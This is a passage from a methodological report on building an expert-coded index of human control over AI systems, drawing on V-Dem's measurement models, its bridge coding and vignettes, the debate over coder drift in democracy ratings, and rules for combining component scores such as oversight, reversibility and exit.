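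The model infers each coder's reliability from how well their ratings rise and fall with those of others who rated the same cases. It assumes that coders are right on average after adjusting for strictness. A coder who alone is right, like the nurse in the earlier example, will therefore lose influence.

### Bridge coding

The model can separate strict coders from lenient ones only if the cases they rate overlap. Suppose Dora rates only the hospital and gives it a 3, while Emil rates only the benefits agency and gives it a 2. The hospital may deserve the higher rating, or Dora may be more lenient than Emil, and the model can't determine which from these two ratings.

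Now suppose Farah rates both and gives each a 2. This suggests that Dora is about one category more lenient than Farah and that Emil is about as strict as she is, so the two organisations are probably similar. Farah is a bridge coder, someone who rates more than one unit so that scores can be compared between units. (In practice the model would need many more ratings than this, because any one of them could be a mistake.)

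V-Dem has between 600 and 700 bridge coders, about one in eight of its coders. According to Coppedge and colleagues, they rate 2.5 countries each on average. The project at first encouraged them to choose a second country with a very different history, because a coder who uses the whole scale reveals more of her thresholds. It now asks them to rate countries that have few bridge coders.

An AI index could use both rules. A coder reveals more by rating a hospital that could manage for months without AI and a port that couldn't manage for a day than by rating two similar hospitals. But bridging works only if she applies the same standard to both. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that a coder may use different thresholds for different countries. Similarly, an expert rating control over AI might excuse something in a small clinic that she would mark down sharply in an army.

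The other limit is how well coders know the extra cases they rate. V-Dem's lateral coders sometimes saw their extra countries very differently from the regular coders, which made scores jump only in the year the lateral coders rated, so V-Dem stopped using their ratings directly in its scores. An AI index likewise should not use a hospital expert's ratings of a power grid directly in its scores.

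### Anchoring vignettes

V-Dem's surveys include invented cases called anchoring vignettes. An expert on French hospitals and an expert on Korean courts can both rate the same vignette, which helps the model place their ratings on a common scale.

For the earlier question about how long an organisation could keep its service going without AI, a vignette might read as follows:

*A port uses an AI system to assign ships to berths. It employs twelve dispatchers, five of whom have done the job by hand. The berth plans are available on paper. Last March the system failed for two days, and the queue doubled but no cargo spoiled.*

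The designers would place this vignette near the boundary between "less than one week" and "at least one week". Similarly, Pemstein and colleagues write each V-Dem vignette to fall near a threshold, because nearly everyone gives the same answer for a case in the middle of a category. They also leave out country names and dates. They space the vignettes' assumed positions evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, but the ratings can shift these positions.

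Writing good vignettes takes several attempts. In its 2018 update, V-Dem replaced roughly the worst-performing fifth, often because coders couldn't agree which of two invented cases was better. Rating vignettes is voluntary for most coders, and response rates among returning coders have often approached 80%. The historians who code the years before 1900 all have to rate the same several hundred vignettes, because each country has only one or two such historians.

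An AI index is closer to the historians' situation and should make vignettes compulsory, especially for the bottom of the scale. The method assumes that coders read a vignette the same way and judge it as they would a real organisation. The second assumption could fail if a coder is strict with an imaginary port and lenient with a company she admires.

### Starting assumptions

The model also needs priors, which are assumptions about each quantity before taking the ratings into account. Priors matter most where ratings are scarce, as they would be in an AI index.

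Models often start by assuming that every case is near the overall average. When V-Dem tried this, the model pulled some northern European countries towards the middle, although coders had given them perfect marks for decades. The Dutch estimate for political killings fell in 2013–14, the only period in which every coder agreed that there were none. V-Dem therefore starts each case from the average of its own ratings, weighted by the coders' stated confidence, and lets the model adjust from there. In effect, V-Dem assumes that all coders use the scale in the same way unless the data show otherwise.

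An index with little overlap would publish scores close to confidence-weighted averages, even if its model were sophisticated, so overconfident coders could have a large influence on the results. The designers should rerun the model with unweighted averages as the starting point and flag any score that changes noticeably.

V-Dem also assumes that coders who rate the same country have similar thresholds, so its model can use colleagues' ratings to help estimate the thresholds of a coder with few ratings. An AI index might group coders by profession, since engineers' thresholds are probably closer to one another than to those of welfare advisers. Pemstein and colleagues say that their limits on how far thresholds can vary are somewhat arbitrary, and any limits for an AI index would initially be at least as arbitrary.

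Assuming that each year's score will resemble the previous year's can blur sudden changes, as V-Dem found when it tested this assumption. Every coder had put Germany during the Holocaust in the lowest category for freedom from political killings, but the country's high post-war scores substantially raised the estimates for the Holocaust years. An index meant to warn of losing control over AI should not smooth its scores this way either.

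### Reading the uncertainty

Even if the model is right, about a third of true values will be outside V-Dem's 68% intervals. In an index of 360 decision domains, that would be about 115 domains. Readers used to 95% intervals could easily overlook this, so the index should state it next to the scores.

Pemstein and colleagues accept the rule of thumb that a score has changed if the 68% intervals for the two years do not overlap, but they prefer to calculate the probability of a change directly. Their software produces 1,800 simulated sets of scores for each question, all consistent with the ratings. If a hospital's score is lower in 2027 than in 2026 in 1,530 of these sets, there is an 85% chance that control fell. This probability is also easier to explain to a minister than a pair of intervals.

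Repeated ratings can make the intervals too narrow. V-Dem's software lets coders drag one answer across many years, so 50 identical ratings may represent a single judgment. If the model counted them as 50 separate agreements, the coders would seem extremely reliable. When no coder changes their rating over a stretch of years, V-Dem therefore merges those years into one observation. Under this rule, five years of unchanged ratings for an AI developer would count once.

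### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true level of political killings in a country, so real data can't show which method estimates it most accurately. In *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) therefore used simulated data. They treated V-Dem's average ratings on political killings as the true scores, kept the real pattern of who had rated which country, and generated artificial ratings from coders who differed in reliability and strictness. They combined three levels of variation in reliability with seven patterns of strictness, and simulated each of the 21 combinations three times.

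When the simulated coders were similar, the model did about as well as a plain average. As they differed more, its estimates came closer to the true scores than the average did. This held even when about 18% of the coders tended to raise their ratings as conditions got worse. A simpler version, which gives each coder one level of strictness instead of a separate set of thresholds, did better only when the differences in strictness were extreme.

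The choice of method mattered less when coders overlapped more. In one set of simulations, Marquardt and Pemstein had every coder rate all years for every country they covered, which linked the average observation to 24 other countries instead of seven. Almost all methods, including the plain average, then had similar errors, as long as coders differed only moderately in reliability and little in strictness. The model kept its advantage when reliability varied a lot.

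These results are good evidence for using a model in a project like V-Dem, but they have limits. The artificial ratings came from a process much like the one the model assumes, which probably helped it. The simulations also gave each coder the same reliability on every case, an assumption that Marquardt and Pemstein call problematic. For example, an expert on hospitals may rate hospitals carefully but guess about power grids. The choice of method may also matter less in practice than in the harsher simulations. On V-Dem's real ratings of political killings, the average's correlations with the six versions of the model were between 0.89 and 0.99.

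*Estimating Latent Traits from Expert Surveys*, also by Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), tested more methods under more assumptions. The average again did about as well as the models when coders differed little, and worse when they differed a lot. Models that assessed each coder without using information from similar coders performed poorly under most conditions. The median did too, although textbooks often recommend it for ordinal scales.

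### A small index where everyone rates everything

V-Dem's coders mostly know one country each, so its model has to adjust for the possibility that some countries have stricter coders than others. An index of 12 frontier developers could avoid this problem by giving 15 coders the same evidence files and having all of them rate every developer.

This also makes the plain average much safer. If Emil rates every developer one category lower than Dora does, he lowers all their averages equally and their order stays the same. This no longer holds if he skips some developers, or if one is already in the lowest category. When a coder leaves, the index team can recalculate the previous year's average without her, so that both years have the same coders. This would have prevented the false improvement at the hospital, but it would not help if a coder's own standards changed between the two years.

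The full model could have too many parameters for a dataset this small. With 15 coders and 12 developers, there are 180 ratings per question. On a five-point scale, the model must estimate four thresholds and a reliability for each coder, plus a position for each developer. That makes 87 quantities, with about two ratings for each. A simpler model, with one level of strictness per coder and the same thresholds and reliability for all coders, would reduce the number to about 31. The 2018 simulations can't show which version is better here, because they kept V-Dem's structure of 174 countries and more than 1,000 coders.

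A weakness of this design is that the same small group supplies every score. Its members may read the same reports, attend the same conferences and trust the same people. If they all miss the same fact, as coders would have with the Medicare breach, the model counts their agreement as evidence of reliability. Marquardt and Pemstein warn that experts who share an error "will reliably agree", and that the problem is very hard to fix once the ratings are in.

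An error that applies to every company is harder still to detect. Adding 0.5 to every z in the formula and, for coders with β = 1, to every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Readers therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people have firm control over AI or every coder is too lenient. The ranking of companies might be correct in both cases, but it doesn't show whether even the best company has enough control.

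Vignettes help only a little, because coders who are too lenient with real companies may be too lenient with invented ones. A better check is to divide the coders at random into two groups, and give one the companies' own documents and the other only outside audits and interviews. If the groups' scores differed by much more than expected from the intervals, the team would know that the result depended heavily on which evidence the coders saw. The team also needs to compare the index's scores with records the coders never saw, such as the results of surprise shutdown tests.

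### How many coders and units

V-Dem's target of five coders is not a statistical requirement. The table shows what the model implies in the best case, where every coder has β = 1, their errors are independent, and the team knows exactly what each coder perceived. Then the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 ÷ √(1 + n) for n coders. Real intervals would be wider, because coders report only rough categories and the model has to estimate their thresholds.

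| Coders per unit | 68% interval | Gap at which two intervals stop overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | ±0.41 | 0.82 |
| 10 | ±0.30 | 0.60 |
| 20 | ±0.22 | 0.44 |

Dora's middle categories are each one point wide, so five coders could distinguish two developers a full category apart, but not half a category apart. Going from five coders to 20 only about halves the interval. If coders share an error, adding more of them makes the estimate more misleading. If 60 coders all placed a company one point too high, the interval would shrink to ±0.13 around the wrong score. Ten coders who rely on different sources would probably give a better estimate than 20 who have read the same press releases.

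The number of units determines how much the model can estimate about each coder. A coder who rates 12 developers and gives ten of them a 2 reveals little about her other thresholds. In the larger design, which has 360 decision domains and 1,800 sets of ratings, 300 coders could each rate six domains. Four could be in the coder's own field, and the other two could be bridges to different sectors or countries.

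No study has established a minimum number of coders for an index of this type. The designers should therefore repeat Marquardt and Pemstein's simulation with their own numbers before recruiting anyone. They could invent true scores for 12 developers, generate ratings from 15 imperfect coders, and see how often the average and each version of the model rank the developers correctly. They should include some runs in which the coders share an error, to show readers how badly every method fails in that case.

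For a pilot, the average is probably the safer headline figure, provided that all coders rate all units and differ only modestly. A company that disputes its score can check an average by hand, but it would need specialists to dispute the model's priors. The team could estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random sets of coders from the panel, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average for each set. It should also publish the model's estimates and investigate any company that the two methods rank differently.

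Bootstrapping can badly understate uncertainty when the panel is small. If three coders all give a developer a 3, every random draw also averages 3, and the interval has zero width. The team should never present such a score as certain. It could publish the model's interval for that developer instead, or report that all three coders gave the same answer.

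## Whether coders' standards shift over time

V-Dem's model can correct for a strict coder as long as she is equally strict every year. If all the coders become stricter at the same time, scores fall even if nothing has changed in the countries they rate. Since 2024, democracy researchers have been arguing over whether this has already happened.

### The case that coders have grown harsher

Expert ratings suggest that democracy has declined worldwide over the past decade or so. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, compared this trend with facts that require little judgment, and mostly found no decline. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote has, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted time in office 234 times. They seriously tried to stay on in 60 of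 those cases and succeeded in 34, but such attempts did not become clearly more common. The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

Little and Meng accept that democracy has eroded in some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, but they doubt that there is a worldwide trend. Leaders who ban opposition parties or control the media usually do so to stay in power, so if more leaders were doing this, ruling parties should be winning elections more often.

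One possible explanation is that coders have grown harsher. They may have read more about democratic decline, or better communications may have exposed more misconduct. They may also expect the country they rate to follow the reported global trend. Another possibility is that leaders have switched to subtler misconduct, which experts notice but simple factual measures don't capture. Little and Meng think that harsher coding explains at least part of the gap, because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should be winning more elections. They acknowledge that leaders may have governed worse and needed the extra manipulation just to win as often as before, but they know of no evidence for this.

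### How a shared shift looks to the model

Dora, the coder from the earlier example, gives cases with a true position of 0.4 an average rating of 1.85. Suppose a year of bad news raises each of her thresholds by 0.5. She is now as strict as Emil, and her average for the same cases drops to 1.41. The model treats her thresholds as fixed, so it interprets the lower ratings as weaker control and moves its estimate for the cases from 0.4 to −0.1, even though control hasn't changed.

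If Dora alone had changed, her colleagues' steady ratings would limit the error. But if every coder's thresholds rise by 0.5, the coders agree with one another as much as before, so the margin of uncertainty doesn't reflect the shift. A slow drift is especially hard to notice. A shift of 0.1 a year would be lost in the noise of a single year's scores, but after five years it would add up to 0.5, which is more than the best-case margin of ±0.41 for a panel of five.

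### The reply from V-Dem's team

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, defend V-Dem, which several of them help to run. They object that recent erosion has mostly involved elected leaders weakening courts, the press and civil society, which Little and Meng's facts hardly cover. When combined into an index, the facts give China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, mainly because its constitution had term limits. Turkey gets its highest score for 1980, the year of a military coup.

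Little and Meng warned against using their index to score individual countries, so these examples don't refute their claim about the global trend. Missing data is a more serious problem. In 43% of cases (one country in one year), the index lacks at least a quarter of its 12 facts, and these gaps are more common where V-Dem records a decline. Leaving those countries out would make the global average look too favorable. However, this argument relies on the disputed V-Dem scores to identify the declining countries.

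Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model probably could not correct for a shift shared by all of a country's coders, so they looked for indirect signs of one. General pessimism should lower scores fairly evenly across countries, but between 2012 and 2022 V-Dem's electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and showed no clear change in more than 100. V-Dem also lets coders revise old ratings, so those who had become harsher might have lowered theirs. However, fewer than 1.4% of experts revised earlier ratings between the 2019 and 2023 releases, and their revisions did not lean towards pessimism.

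Neither result is strong evidence against a shared shift. Because coders choose among a few categories, slightly stricter standards would mainly change the ratings of countries near a boundary between two answers, so some countries would appear to decline while others stayed the same. The lack of revisions is also consistent with a false trend, because a coder who becomes stricter creates one only if she leaves her old ratings unchanged, as nearly all of V-Dem's coders do.

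### Predicting expert scores from facts

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues developed a better way to use facts to test whether coders' standards have shifted. They collected 26 facts about each of 167 countries, such as the largest party's share of the vote and whether power had changed hands. They then trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict existing democracy scores from these facts. They used only training data from before 2000, when talk of democratic backsliding was still rare. When they gave the model the facts for later years, it predicted what the scores would have been if coders had kept translating facts into scores as they had before 2000.

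The table shows the global averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, for V-Dem's electoral index and Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties.

| | 2001 | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, published | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.494 |
| V-Dem, predicted from facts | 0.498 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, published | 0.541 | 0.565 | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, predicted from facts | 0.563 | 0.633 | 0.641 |

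V-Dem's published average is never more than 0.048 from the prediction, a difference Weitzel and colleagues consider minute. Nearly all the published averages also fall within the predictions' margin of error. But V-Dem's recorded decline is also minute. Its average fell by 0.037 between 2012 and 2022, while the prediction rose by 0.009, so the gap that opened up between them is larger than the decline. The predictions do show a slight downturn from 2018, and Weitzel and colleagues suggest that "stasis" describes the period better than backsliding.

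The gap for Freedom House became large only after 2005 and reached 0.115 in 2022. Around 2005, Freedom House reworded some questions and guidelines and increased its staff of analysts from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues suspect these changes caused the gap, and conclude that Freedom House's scores are probably unreliable for tracking change over time. An AI index could create a similar false trend just by revising its questionnaire.

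This method tests whether an index is consistent over time, but can't show whether its scores are correct. If leaders adopted methods that didn't affect the 26 facts, a gap would open even if coders' standards never changed. Weitzel and colleagues reply that serious restrictions on the media should eventually help ruling parties win elections, which would show up in the facts.

### Studying the experts themselves

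*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) used 19 survey waves from Bright Line Watch, a group that asks American political scientists and the public to rate US democracy. It found that the most engaged experts were not the most pessimistic. In October 2022, experts who posted about American democracy on Twitter at least once a week rated it at 66 out of 100. Other experts on Twitter gave it 68, and experts who didn't use Twitter gave it 65. In a later survey covering 13 countries, experts whom V-Dem had invited to be coders gave higher average ratings than uninvited experts for every country except Turkey.

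These comparisons are between groups of experts at the same time, so the differences could have stayed the same even if the whole profession had become harsher. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their surveys began only in 2017, after the suspected bias would have started. The comparison with the public is slightly more informative. Experts consistently rated US democracy about 10 points higher than the public did, and the gap did not shrink. But the public had been reading much of the same news, so its standards may have shifted too.

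In the most direct test so far, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*) surveyed 334 of V-Dem's coders and preregistered their main analyses. Of these coders, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half of the 334 answered a question about the global trend first, and the rest began with their country of expertise. If global pessimism affects judgments about individual countries, the coders who began with the global question should have been more negative about their country of expertise.

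On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), they rated the trend in their own country slightly lower than the others did, at 0.31 on average compared with 0.35. The difference of −0.04 was not statistically significant (95% interval from −0.11 to 0.02). The survey also asked about the trend in restaurant quality, and the global question significantly lowered those ratings, by 0.08.

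Marquardt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts can keep their global pessimism out of the subject they know best. That may be true, but the effects on democracy and restaurant ratings were not significantly different. The experiment also had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, compared with 87% for an effect of 0.10, so it is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. Only about 20% of the eligible coders took part, although they had coded their countries much as the others had. The experiment used a question to remind coders of an opinion they already held, which can't reproduce the effect of reading alarming news for ten years.

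The study also compared coders' opinions with the ratings they had given V-Dem. Their ratings were more closely related to their views of their own country than to their views of the world. In a simulation, a panel as pessimistic about the world as the real coders recorded a typical change of −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. An equally optimistic panel recorded 0.04. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most. This is reasonable for countries with steep declines, but the average change in the real ratings from 2012 to 2023 was also only −0.03. A small bias could therefore matter a lot for the global trend. (The simulation relies on correlations, so it can't show that pessimism caused the lower ratings.)

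Little and Meng responded to the earlier critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), noting that nobody had disputed the flat election figures or directly tested for a bias that changes over time. The 2025 experiment comes closer to a direct test, but it tests the effect of a reminder rather than a gradual change in standards.

Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, criticizes the idea of objectivity behind Little and Meng's argument. She distinguishes three aspects of objectivity and proposes "coherence objectivity", which she considers better suited to measuring concepts like democracy. An index that publishes trends needs its coders to apply the same standards every year, whichever conception is right.

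Together, the replies make a large bias in V-Dem's scores unlikely. They don't rule out a small one, which could still account for much of a small global decline.

### What carries over to AI

An index of human control would probably be more vulnerable to this problem than V-Dem. Many of its coders would hold strong views on the risks of AI. Those views alone would not create a false trend, but one would arise if many coders changed their minds at once.

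AI incidents could easily have this effect. In the summer and autumn of 2026, a coder would have read about the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and OpenAI's pauses within a few months. She might then have given a hospital's scheduling system a lower rating, even though nothing had changed at the hospital. Little and Meng cite research by Nils Weidmann that found no evidence that democracy coders became more pessimistic after particular events. This is mildly reassuring, but V-Dem's coders usually have years of knowledge about the country they rate. Coders who know little about how a developer works internally may rely more on the news.

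Standards could also become more lenient as people get used to AI. A coder in 2026 might be alarmed by a benefits agency where no human reads the claims, but by 2031, if most agencies work this way, she might call the same arrangement adequate. If human control and coders' thresholds both fell by the same amount, the published score would not change. For an index meant to detect a gradual loss of control, this would be worse than a false alarm, because people tend to investigate a sudden drop but ignore an unchanged score.

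The AI index would also lack a long record from before the suspected bias. Weitzel and colleagues could train their model on V-Dem scores going back to 1900. Coders could now rate human control as it was in 2015, but they would apply their 2026 standards. The index's managers therefore need to start checking for drift in the first year.

### Four checks for drift

The simplest check is to have coders rate some of the same vignettes every year. The vignette about an invented port with twelve dispatchers never changes, so if coders rate it lower in 2027 than in 2026, their standards have probably risen. Suppose a hospital's average rating falls from 2.8 to 2.2 while the same coders' average for ten repeated vignettes falls from 2.5 to 2.0. Stricter standards then probably account for about 0.5 points of the hospital's 0.6-point fall.

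Even a small panel could detect such a shift. If 15 coders rated ten vignettes again, they would produce 150 changes in ratings to average. If the random part of each change has a standard deviation of 0.8 points and is independent of the others, the standard error of the average is 0.8 ÷ √150, or about 0.07. A shared shift of 0.2 points would then usually be visible. But coders may remember and repeat their old answers, so the designers should mix the repeated vignettes with new ones. Coders might also become harsher towards real companies but not towards invented ports, and the vignettes would not reveal that change.

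Recoding past years would help show whether coders' standards have shifted. In 2029, coders could rate some organisations again for 2026 without seeing their earlier answers. They would need the original evidence files, because a breach discovered in 2027 could justify a lower 2026 rating even if their standards had not changed. Since they may also remember what happened later, the index should give the 2026 and 2029 files to new coders as well, in random order. The new coders would judge both years at about the same time, so their estimate of the trend should be largely free of drift. V-Dem has taken a step in this direction since 2020 by asking new coders to rate selected dates going back to 1900.

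Randomising the order of questions would show whether recent news affects ratings. Half the coders could answer a question about global trends in AI before rating their own cases, and the other half could answer it afterwards. This check needs a large panel. If answers vary as much as they did in the V-Dem experiment, a panel of 15 giving one answer each could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A panel of 300 could detect effects of about 0.1. Neither panel would detect a slow change that affected both halves equally.

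The last check is to publish a series of observable facts alongside the expert scores. (The validity tests would help decide which facts are suitable.) After a few years, researchers could train a model to predict the scores from the facts and watch for a growing gap between predicted and actual scores, as Weitzel and colleagues did. Twelve developers would provide only 36 cases in three years, which is too few. Using 360 decision domains instead would provide 1,080, although a domain's scores will often be similar from one year to the next.

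Facts could also help correct the scores. Little and Meng describe a model the political scientist Christopher Fariss built for human rights, where monitors have become better at finding abuses. His model lets standards change over time, but it needs some variables that changing standards don't affect.

No single check can settle whether control or coders' standards have changed, but combining them narrows the possibilities:

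| Expert scores | Repeated vignettes | Observable facts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Steady | Worsen | Control has weakened |
| Fall | Fall by as much | Steady | Coders have become stricter |
| Fall | Steady | Steady | Control has weakened in ways the facts miss, or coders have become stricter only with real cases |
| Steady | Rise | Worsen | Control has weakened, and coders have got used to it |

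When the checks suggest drift, the index's managers should publish adjusted scores alongside the originals. They should decide how to adjust the scores before they see the year's ratings, so that nobody can accuse them of picking a method that produces the trend they wanted.

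## Combining the components into a score

A statistical model can give a decision domain separate scores for oversight, contestability, reversibility and exit, but many readers will want a single number. To produce this composite score, designers need an aggregation rule, which is a formula for combining the component scores. Their choice of rule implies a claim about human control. Adding the scores implies that good oversight can make up for poor reversibility, while multiplying them implies that good oversight is worth less when people can't undo anything.

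### What each rule assumes

In the table, O, C, R and E are a domain's scores for oversight, contestability, reversibility and exit, each from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

| Rule | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (O + C + R + E) ÷ 4 | The components are substitutes, so a gain of 0.1 on one makes up for a loss of 0.1 on another |
| Product | O × C × R × E | The components depend on one another, so each counts only as far as the others are present |
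| Geometric mean | (O × C × R × E)^¼ | The same as for the product, but four scores of 0.5 give 0.5 |
| Minimum | The lowest of O, C, R and E | The weakest component decides, and the others don't matter |

*The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (Skaaning and Hudson, 2026) describes how International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, chooses between rules for combining components. The choice depends on whether a low score on one component reduces the value of another, and whether a high score can make up for a low one. For example, International IDEA multiplies a score for competitive elections by a score for the right to vote, because neither makes up for the lack of the other. Many countries today let all adults vote but have little real competition, and in the past many had fierce competition among a small electorate.

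V-Dem's electoral index combines addition and multiplication, because Coppedge and colleagues think there are good arguments for both. If the government bans opposition candidates, it hardly matters that every adult can vote. This follows the political scientist Giovanni Sartori, who held that every defining attribute of a concept is necessary. But people without a vote are still better off if they can protest and read independent newspapers, as they could in Switzerland before 1971 but not in Italy under Mussolini. The index is therefore

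½ × (elected officials ÷ 8 + suffrage ÷ 8 + clean elections ÷ 4 + freedom of association ÷ 4 + freedom of expression ÷ 4) + ½ × (the product of the same five scores)

Coppedge and colleagues give the two halves equal weight because they have no strong reason to prefer either. Within the sum, elected officials and suffrage each get half the weight of the other components, since a country can do well on both just by having the right formal institutions. A dictatorship that held sham elections with universal suffrage could score 1 on both and 0 on everything else. Its total would be 0.125, compared with 0.2 if all five components had equal weights.

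### Two domains and five rules

Suppose domain A scores 0.9 on oversight, 0.8 on contestability, 0.1 on reversibility and 0.8 on exit. Its reviewers are attentive, its appeals are fair and it could change suppliers, but it couldn't run for long without AI or undo most mistakes. Domain B scores 0.5 on all four components.

| Rule | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.50 | A |
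| Half mean, half product | 0.35 | 0.28 | A |
| Product | 0.058 | 0.063 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.49 | 0.50 | B |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |

The designers could therefore rank either domain first without changing any rating. Contestability belongs outside the narrow core of the index, but even without it, the ranking depends on the rule. A still leads on the mean and the half-and-half rule, and B leads on the other three. B's lead on the geometric mean widens, with B scoring 0.50 and A scoring 0.42.

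None of these rules quite fits what the core is supposed to measure. People can't stop or replace a faulty AI system unless they notice the fault, so oversight is necessary. But once they notice it, they could either go back to working without the system (reversibility) or switch to another one (exit).

This suggests combining reversibility and exit into one score first, then taking the geometric mean of that score and the oversight score. If either reversibility or exit is enough on its own, designers should use the higher of the two scores, which gives A √(0.9 × 0.8), or 0.85. If people need both, designers should use the lower score, which gives A √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.30. B gets 0.50 in both cases.

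The right version depends largely on how long it takes to change suppliers. A music service could tolerate a poor system for the year it takes to replace it. An electricity grid might have to stop using its system within the hour, and a contract with a second supplier would not help. For high-stakes domains, designers should assume that people need to be able both to switch suppliers and to operate without the system.

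### Why democracy indices can be relaxed about the rule

V-Dem has good evidence that its choice of formula makes little difference to its electoral index. Coppedge and colleagues compared the official version with five others: a pure sum, a pure product, one that gave the sum twice the weight of the product, one that did the reverse, and one that gave suffrage six times the weight of the other terms in the sum. The official scores' correlations with the alternatives range from 0.94 to 0.99. The main difference is that the average score is closer to zero the more a formula relies on multiplication.

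They attribute this to strong correlations between the components. For example, most countries with clean elections also have a free press. If each country's component scores were all equal to one another, every rule in the table would rank the countries in the same order.

Nobody has measured these correlations for human control over AI, and there is reason to expect weaker ones. In the earlier licensing office example, better monitoring led managers to cut staff, so reversibility fell as oversight improved. Suppose the office's oversight score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 while its reversibility score fell from 0.6 to 0.2. The mean of the two would fall only from 0.50 to 0.45, which readers might dismiss as noise, while the minimum would halve from 0.4 to 0.2. An index that used the mean could therefore miss the kind of gradual loss of control it was built to detect.

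V-Dem's correlations also cover everything from dictatorships to full democracies. Two formulas can produce closely correlated scores over such a wide range and still rank similar cases differently. Most frontier AI developers may well have similar scores, so their ranking would depend more on the choice of formula.

A pilot should therefore check how closely the components move together before anyone combines them. *The Global State of Democracy Indices* (Tufis and Hudson, 2026) describes the checks that International IDEA runs on its indicators. IDEA calculates the correlation between each pair, which is usually between 0.6 and 0.9, and uses factor analysis to see whether one underlying trait accounts for most of what the indicators share. It also calculates Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a group of indicators moves together. The usual minimum is 0.80, and 16 of the 28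 indices tested scored above 0.90.

If indicators pass these checks, it is reasonable to treat them as symptoms of one trait, and losing one of them does little harm. But an indicator that fails the checks can still be important. For example, overseers' information, time, skill and authority might be almost unrelated across organisations, and a factor analysis would then give little weight to whichever one didn't vary with the rest. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists this as a weakness of the method. If 40 hospitals had well-informed, skilled reviewers but only half of them let those reviewers overrule the AI, whether reviewers had that authority would be the most important thing to know about each hospital.

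Even V-Dem's indicators don't overlap completely. The V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) reports how much of each indicator's variation is not shared with the others in its group. The figure is 64% for the question about election violence described earlier, the highest of the eight indicators of clean elections, but V-Dem still keeps the question.

### Problems with products and minimums

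Multiplying the component scores seems natural if each component is necessary for control, but the product shrinks as designers add components. An organisation that scores 0.9 on every component gets 0.66 with four components and 0.35 with ten. If designers added goal-setting as a fifth component and domain B scored 0.5 on it, B's product would halve from 0.063 to 0.031. Readers comparing the two editions of the index would mistake this drop for a collapse in control.

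V-Dem's half-and-half formula has a milder version of this problem. International IDEA calls scores below 0.4 low and scores above 0.7 high. By those standards, B is mid-range on every component, but V-Dem's formula gives it a low overall score of 0.28. The geometric mean avoids this, since the mean of four scores of 0.5 stays at 0.5 when a fifth score of 0.5 is added.

Both the product and the geometric mean also need a zero that means "none". Skaaning and Hudson rescale each index so that 0 is the worst performance in their data and 1 is the best. For some indices, such as suffrage, 0 also means complete absence, but for many it doesn't. If an AI index rescaled its components this way and then multiplied them, the developer with the worst reversibility would get a total of 0, even if it could manage without its systems for a week. Its total could also change if another developer joined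 the index and did worse. The designers should instead fix the ends of each scale with written descriptions, such as "could not keep the service going for a day".

The minimum has a different weakness, because it picks out whichever component the coders underrated. Suppose the random error in each component score has a standard deviation of 0.05. B's true minimum is 0.50, but the lowest of its four estimated scores would average about 0.45. With ten components it would average about 0.42, even though B's control was the same. For a domain with one clearly weak component, like A, the error in the minimum is the full error in that component's score. The mean of the four scores would have half as much error if their errors were independent.

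The minimum also rises only when an organisation improves its weakest component. A hospital could double the share of AI errors that its reviewers catch, and its overall score would stay the same if it already scored lower on reversibility. The minimum is therefore a poor measure of progress, but it is still useful as a warning beside another score.

### Thresholds

Some designers might want contestability to count for more once people have basic control. A right to appeal is worth something even if nobody can withdraw the system, but it is worth more if somebody can. V-Dem has a formula for a similar idea. Its other four indices each combine the electoral score, P, with a score for another principle, H, such as the quality of public deliberation:

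0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × H + 0.5 × P^1.585 × H

Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect score on the other principle would get a total of 0.5. If q is 0.5 raised to that exponent, the formula gives 0.25q + 0.25 + 0.5q = 0.5, so q is ⅓. The exponent is therefore log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.585.

The effect of H on the total increases gradually with P. Raising H from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 to a country's total if P is 0 (no electoral democracy), 0.42 if P is 0.5, and 0.75 if P is 1.

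In an AI index, P could be the core score for human control and H could be contestability, but the anchor would be hard to choose. Coppedge and colleagues used 0.5 because countries above that score tend to count as electoral democracies in a minimal sense. No comparable point exists for AI. If the designers anchored the formula at 0.4, the exponent would be 1.2, and at 0.6 it would be 2.15. Until people have experience of what a score of 0.5 means in practice, an exponent with three decimal places would be falsely precise. It is simpler to report contestability separately.

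A hard threshold is easier to explain, but it means a small change in one component can change the total a lot. Suppose the index used the mean but capped the total at 0.4 whenever a core component fell below 0.2. Domain A would score 0.40 if its reversibility were 0.19 and 0.68 if it were 0.21. Coders can't measure reversibility that precisely, so the 0.28 gap could be due to chance.

### Setting the weights

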